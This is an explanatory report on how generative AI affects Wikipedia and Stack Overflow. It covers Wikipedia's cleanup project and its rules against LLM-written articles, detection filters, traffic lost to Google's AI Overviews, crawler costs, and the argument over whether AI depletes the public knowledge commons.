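Volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in late 2023 to find and remove poor AI-written text. It grew from a small group into a coordinated effort across the encyclopedia during 2025, according to The Wikipedian's *The Top Ten Wikipedia Stories of 2025* (2025). Editors look for leftover chatbot phrases such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", citations unrelated to the subject, and promotional words such as "breathtaking". A public guide lists these and weaker signs, including heavy use of "moreover" and curly quotation marks. Any editor can use the guide, but so can anyone who wants to remove the signs before posting. Stack Overflow's moderators keep their own list secret.

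The English Wikipedia's rules became stricter in three steps:

- In August 2025, editors allowed speedy deletion of articles that somebody had obviously generated with minimal human input. This spared them a week of discussion over the worst cases. One reviewer of new drafts had complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".
- In November 2025, they adopted a guideline against using language models to generate new articles. It also covered articles without the obvious signs, but it did not cover text that people added to existing articles.
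- In March 2026, they prohibited the use of language models to generate or rewrite the content of any article. Editors may still use them to copyedit their own writing and to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia.

Ilyas Lebleu, a founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup, called speedy deletion a "band-aid", since suspect articles that don't meet its strict conditions can stay up for a week during the normal deletion discussion. Speedy deletion also does little about the fault Wiki Education found most often. An article with polished prose and real sources may show no obvious sign of AI, and most of the edits Wiki Education reversed looked acceptable at first.

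The March 2026 rule applies to such articles, but editors still have to recognise them. Wiki Education handles this among its own participants by presuming that flagged text is unreliable. Staff first remove the text from the live article, then ask the contributor to quote the source passage that supports each claim. If the contributor can do so, the text can return. This shifts much of the checking from the reviewer to the contributor, and nobody has to prove that a chatbot wrote the text. If Pangram is wrong, an honest contributor loses some time but can still get the text back.

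The English Wikipedia has also added automatic checks. Since December 2025, an edit filter has compared edits with a set of patterns to find possible AI-written text. Since September 16, 2026, another has looked for citations that may come from a chatbot. On September 24, the site began warning people who paste text containing hidden data from a major chatbot. The warning may stop people who don't know the rule, as the banner did on Stack Overflow, but anyone can avoid it by retyping the text. None of these tools checks whether a source supports a claim, but Wiki Education is looking for a way to automate that check.

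### Permitted uses and other languages

Volunteers have also resisted AI-written text from the Wikimedia Foundation. In June 2025 the Foundation began testing AI-generated summaries of articles, and editors objected that mistakes in them would damage readers' trust in Wikipedia. One called the plan a "ghastly idea". The Foundation halted the test the same month, though it remained interested in other uses of generative AI.

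Many editors accept AI for tasks other than drafting. In 2023, the English Wikipedia community thought a complete ban would be too harsh because the tools helped some editors work faster. Wiki Education asked students in seven classes to fill in a survey each time they used AI for their Wikipedia assignments, and in 87% of the 102 responses, students said it was helpful. They used it to find gaps in articles, locate sources and correct grammar, and none reported using it to draft text. The survey was informal and relied on self-reports. These uses are also less risky than drafting. For example, a student who follows up a suggested source has to open it, and will soon discover if it is useless.

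Translation is a harder exception. It can bring knowledge to readers of smaller languages, but it can also carry an AI-written article's mistakes into another edition, where volunteers may not be able to read the original sources. Wiki Education discourages AI-assisted translation even though the English Wikipedia allows it.

The English prohibition doesn't apply to other language editions, but the Foundation's software has shown the paste warning by default in every language since October 8, 2026. The amount of AI-written text in other languages is even less certain than in English. In the August 2024 sample, at least one of the two detectors flagged 7.1% of new articles in English, 6.9% in Italian, 6.4% in German and 5.5% in French. These figures include false alarms, and the detectors probably miss more AI-written text outside English. One Italian contributor, who had translated articles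 from French, accounted for 57 of the 206 flagged Italian articles. Some editions relied heavily on automation long before ChatGPT, and those in Swedish and Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, contain millions of automatically produced pages.

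## Lost readers, crawler costs and the argument over depletion

A search engine or chatbot can weaken a site by giving readers its content directly, because some of those who stop visiting would have become contributors or, on Wikipedia, donors. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this the "paradox of re-use", a term from a 2015 workshop paper by Dario Taraborelli. The original example was Google's information boxes, which showed facts from Wikipedia beside the search results and so gave people less reason to click. Links inside the boxes eased the problem somewhat, but chatbots were much less likely to link to their sources.

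### Wikipedia's readers

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views on Wikipedia in recent months were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. Marshall Miller, who announced the figure in *New user trends on Wikipedia*, blamed AI answers and people increasingly looking for information on social media. The Foundation noticed the fall only after it improved its bot detection and found that many apparent readers in May and June 2025 were bots disguised as people. The figure therefore depends partly on how well the Foundation can tell bots from people, and it doesn't show how much of the fall AI caused.

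An early study, *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024), compared six Wikipedia language editions from places where ChatGPT was available with six from places where it was not. It found no significant drop in reading or editing, although growth was generally smaller where ChatGPT was available.

Totals for a whole Wikipedia edition can hide losses in the articles that a chatbot replaces most easily. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, looked for such losses in 2,206 popular English articles created since January 2020. They had GPT-3.5, the model most ChatGPT users had in 2023, write an encyclopedia article under each title, and measured how closely each result resembled the real article. Among articles up to six months old, those that ChatGPT could imitate well lost about 29,000 monthly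 views relative to the others after ChatGPT's release. They also lost about seven edits a month, but that estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and for older articles the effect on editing was close to zero.

These losses are only relative, because activity on the articles that ChatGPT imitated well hardly changed while the others gained views and edits. Nearly all of these young articles date from after September 2021, when GPT-3.5's training data ended. The articles ChatGPT imitated badly were probably more often about recent events, which attract readers for reasons unrelated to AI. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), two of whom also worked on the study, cite it as evidence that people both read and write less on Wikipedia where ChatGPT is a good substitute. The study's evidence on writing is too weak to support that claim about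 writing.

### Google's AI summaries

The evidence is better for AI Overviews, the AI-written answers Google places above its search results. Google made them standard for American users in May 2024 but only began doing so in the European Union in early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this delay to study search referrals, the visits that reach Wikipedia through links in search results. It compares each English article with its German or French version, with data from December 2023 to December 2024 on about 500,000 pairs of articles in each comparison.

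Referrals to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate a loss of about 100 million visits a month. The percentage loss among readers who saw the summaries must have been larger, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole fall, their search visits dropped by roughly 13%. The actual figure was probably somewhat lower, because Google extended the feature to other countries during 2024.

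The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. An earlier version of the study put the fall at about 15%, a figure that *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) still cites. In the current version, a comparison with Japanese articles gives 16.5%, although it covers a shorter period and a less similar readership. The German and French estimates also use only five months of data from before the change. If English traffic normally falls relative to German traffic over the summer, for example because American schools close earlier, the method would attribute that fall to Google. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested how far the trends could have drifted apart for other reasons before the result lost statistical significance. The limit was about 40% of the largest monthly change before May 2024 for German and 35% for French.

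Google replies that its summaries help publishers because they make searching easier, encourage people to search more and include links to useful pages. Wikipedia is among the sources that AI summaries cite most often, but its search traffic still seems to have fallen. Reddit may have done better. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study that found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities after exposure to AI Overviews. A field experiment with 1,000 users supports the wider concern about publishers. According to Xu and colleagues, the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied.

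Exposure to AI Overviews has also changed since 2024. When Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, an AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. People who want a quick fact often type a question, and they are the readers Wikipedia can most easily lose. It is still unknown whether Wikipedia loses editors along with them. Earlier research suggests that larger audiences encourage people to contribute, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did not measure editing.

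### Crawlers

AI companies' crawlers keep downloading Wikipedia's pages, so its costs do not fall with its human readership. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that the bandwidth it used for images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed most of the growth to programs collecting material for AI models.

A crawler's visit also tends to cost more than a person's. People mostly read the same popular pages, so the Foundation keeps copies of them in data centres close to readers. Crawlers request everything, including pages that hardly anyone opens, which the Foundation has to send from its main data centres. Bots made about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive requests. They also leave less spare capacity for surges of human interest, such as the one that slowed the site for some readers after former US president Jimmy Carter died in December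 2024. Wikipedia's free bulk copies of its text could replace some of this crawling if developers used them.

### The depletion argument

Critics of generative AI argue that it is using up the commons it learned from. Their argument has five premises:

1. Chatbots replace exchanges that people would otherwise have had in public.
2. Those exchanges would have been valuable.
3. The private conversations that replace them do not return to the public.
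4. Future models need fresh public text.
5. Nothing else can supply what that text supplied.

The first three are enough to show that the public loses something. The stronger claim, that AI will also damage itself, needs all five.

The evidence that chatbots replace public exchanges is strong for Stack Overflow and weak for Wikipedia's editors. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that a fall in activity on one site may only mean that the same reasoning has moved elsewhere, such as to companies' internal wikis or private chats. But critics are worried about exactly that move to private chats, so the objection works only if people have moved to other public places. The growth in Reddit comments suggests that some may have. Nobody has yet followed the same programmers across enough sites to say how many.

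The value of the lost exchanges depends on what people would have asked. Another beginner's question about sorting a list adds almost nothing, but Stack Overflow has also lost most of its advanced questions. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that people may spend the time they save on harder problems and publish those results instead. They treat this as a hypothesis to test, and the fall in advanced questions gives no sign of it on Stack Overflow itself. Contributors may also lose a way to show employers what they can do. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that programmers use their Stack Overflow answers for this purpose, which a private chat can't serve.

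Kallel and El Louadi argue that AI could enlarge the commons by making it easier to turn a one-off fix into documentation that others can use. But chatbot users have little reason to do this extra work once their problem is solved, whereas people who used Stack Overflow published their problem by asking for help.

But the AI companies still have the conversations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this could make the market more concentrated even if the models kept improving.

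### Better coding models with fewer questions

There were good reasons to expect models to get worse. Han and colleagues note that some of the last major models whose developers disclosed their training data, including Meta's LLaMA, used text from Stack Exchange. Researchers had also shown that models degrade when developers repeatedly train them on other models' output, which is called model collapse. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compare this to photocopying a photocopy.

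Yet models became far better at programming while new questions on Stack Overflow nearly stopped. In October 2023, the best model tested on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from public software projects, solved about 2% of them. By late 2025, leading models solved around 80% of a hand-checked subset. The subset is somewhat easier, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

This is strong evidence against the claim that coding models need a large, steady flow of new Stack Overflow questions. It doesn't show that the models never needed the site, because their developers still have the archive of older posts. It also provides little evidence about tools too new to appear in that archive, and any shortage should show up first with those tools.

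AI companies have several other sources of material, and each replaces a different part of what Stack Overflow provided:

- **Documentation** explains how a new tool is supposed to work. It is less useful when the tool does something its makers did not expect, which is often why people ask for help.
- **Public code** shows how programmers actually use a tool, and the bug reports that accompany it record many failures. But finished code rarely explains which other approaches the programmer tried and why they failed.
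- **Automatically checked tasks** let a model write a program, run it against tests and learn from the result without a human answer. The tests can't show whether they check the right thing, or which of two working programs will be easier to maintain.
- **User logs** come closest to Stack Overflow, since they contain new problems and sometimes show whether the solution worked. They are private, and a user who gives up may never explain what went wrong.

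Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can produce new knowledge where a computer can check the answer, as in games, formal proofs and searches for faster algorithms. Much of programming is like this, so it is probably one of the fields in which AI depends least on continued public discussion. But no test can confirm many of the facts in Wikipedia, such as the result of a local election or the date of a battle, so somebody has to find and read a source. The results from coding models are therefore not a good reason to think that AI could do without Wikipedia's editors.

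### Models of knowledge collapse

Two theoretical models describe how AI could leave society knowing less, even if each person who uses it benefits. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In his simulation, 25 people choose between drawing an idea from the whole curve and drawing one more easily from an AI that offers only the middle. The public's picture of the world comes from the 100 most recent draws.

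When the AI is no cheaper, the public picture ends up 0.09 from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. A 20% discount raises this to 0.22, and a 50% discount to 0.40. These numbers follow from Peterson's assumptions and don't measure any real chatbot. His default AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, which is over 40% of the curve. The harm is minimal if the cut-off is two standard deviations, and smaller if people quickly notice that rare ideas have become more valuable. The narrowing gets steadily worse only if each new generation mistakes the public picture it inherits for the whole range of knowledge.

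Acemoglu and colleagues are concerned with effort instead of variety. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People who study their own case also add a little to general knowledge, but they have no personal incentive to do so. AI gives them good advice about the case, so they study less and the shared stock shrinks. The stock changes from one period to the next as follows:

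1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + C) + Σ²

X is the precision of general knowledge, C is what people's combined effort adds to it, and Σ² is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. In an invented example with Σ² = 0.1, X stays at 5 as long as C is 5 in each period. If AI halves C to 2.5, X falls to about 3.9. It then falls further because case-specific study is less useful to people who understand less of the general subject, so they study even less.

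Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. In the model, the cost of effort e is eᵅ/α, and general knowledge can fall to zero and stay there only if α is below 1.25. This means that people cut their effort by more than 4% when the marginal reward for it falls by 1%. Above 1.25 there is no sudden collapse, but more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge.

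Kallel and El Louadi object that nobody has measured this response, and that it probably varies a great deal. Doctors, for instance, have licences and reputations to protect. They also reject the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, citing AlphaFold, an AI system that predicted protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to let AI supply some general knowledge. In that version, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but more accurate advice still lowers it. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model assumes identical generations that never overlap, and people who all want the same things.

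The assumption that people have no personal incentive to share also fits Stack Overflow badly, because its reputation points reward sharing. The model is more convincing when such rewards weaken, for example because fewer people read and upvote answers. Its most distinctive prediction, according to Kallel and El Louadi, is that AI advice will eventually get worse in the affected fields, but in programming it has improved so far.

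### Payment, credit and protest

Wikimedia Enterprise, which the Foundation launched in 2021, charges large companies for fast and reliable access to Wikipedia's content. Google was an early customer, and in January 2026 the Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity had also joined. These contracts can pay for servers and give companies a reason to stop crawling. But the text is free under its licence, so the Foundation can charge only for convenience, and a company that finds the price too high can go back to crawling. The contracts also don't bring back readers who might have become editors.

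Crediting sources could bring some readers back if people follow the links. The results for AI Overviews suggest that too few do, even when Wikipedia is cited. Links also don't always show where an answer came from. Xu and colleagues split AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest going beyond links, with traffic reports that outsiders can audit and payments based on how much each source contributed to an answer.

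Stack Overflow has sold access to its data more directly. In May 2024 it announced a partnership that gave OpenAI access to its posts, and OpenAI promised to credit the site in ChatGPT. The companies did not publish the price, and contributors received no share. Some deleted their answers or replaced them with protest messages. Moderators restored the posts and suspended some of the protesters. Contributors had little legal power to withdraw their work, since they had licensed it irrevocably when they posted it. Deleting it would probably have hurt other programmers more than OpenAI, because copies of the archive had been circulating for years.

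Licensing gives Stack Overflow a reason to restrict data it used to give away. In July 2024 the company began asking people who downloaded the site's data to agree not to use it for training language models. This protects data the company can sell, but it makes the commons less open. The income also gives programmers no new reason to post, and without new posts the archive will become less valuable to AI companies as it ages.

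Acemoglu and colleagues propose that regulators limit the accuracy of AI advice so that people keep learning for themselves. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically unrealistic, because no developer wants to make its product worse and countries would have to enforce the limit together. They prefer the other remedy in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, which is to get better at collecting and sharing what people learn. Stack Overflow, for example, could make it easy for programmers who solve a new problem with a chatbot to publish the solution. They would still have to test it and write it up themselves, because the site bans AI-written answers.
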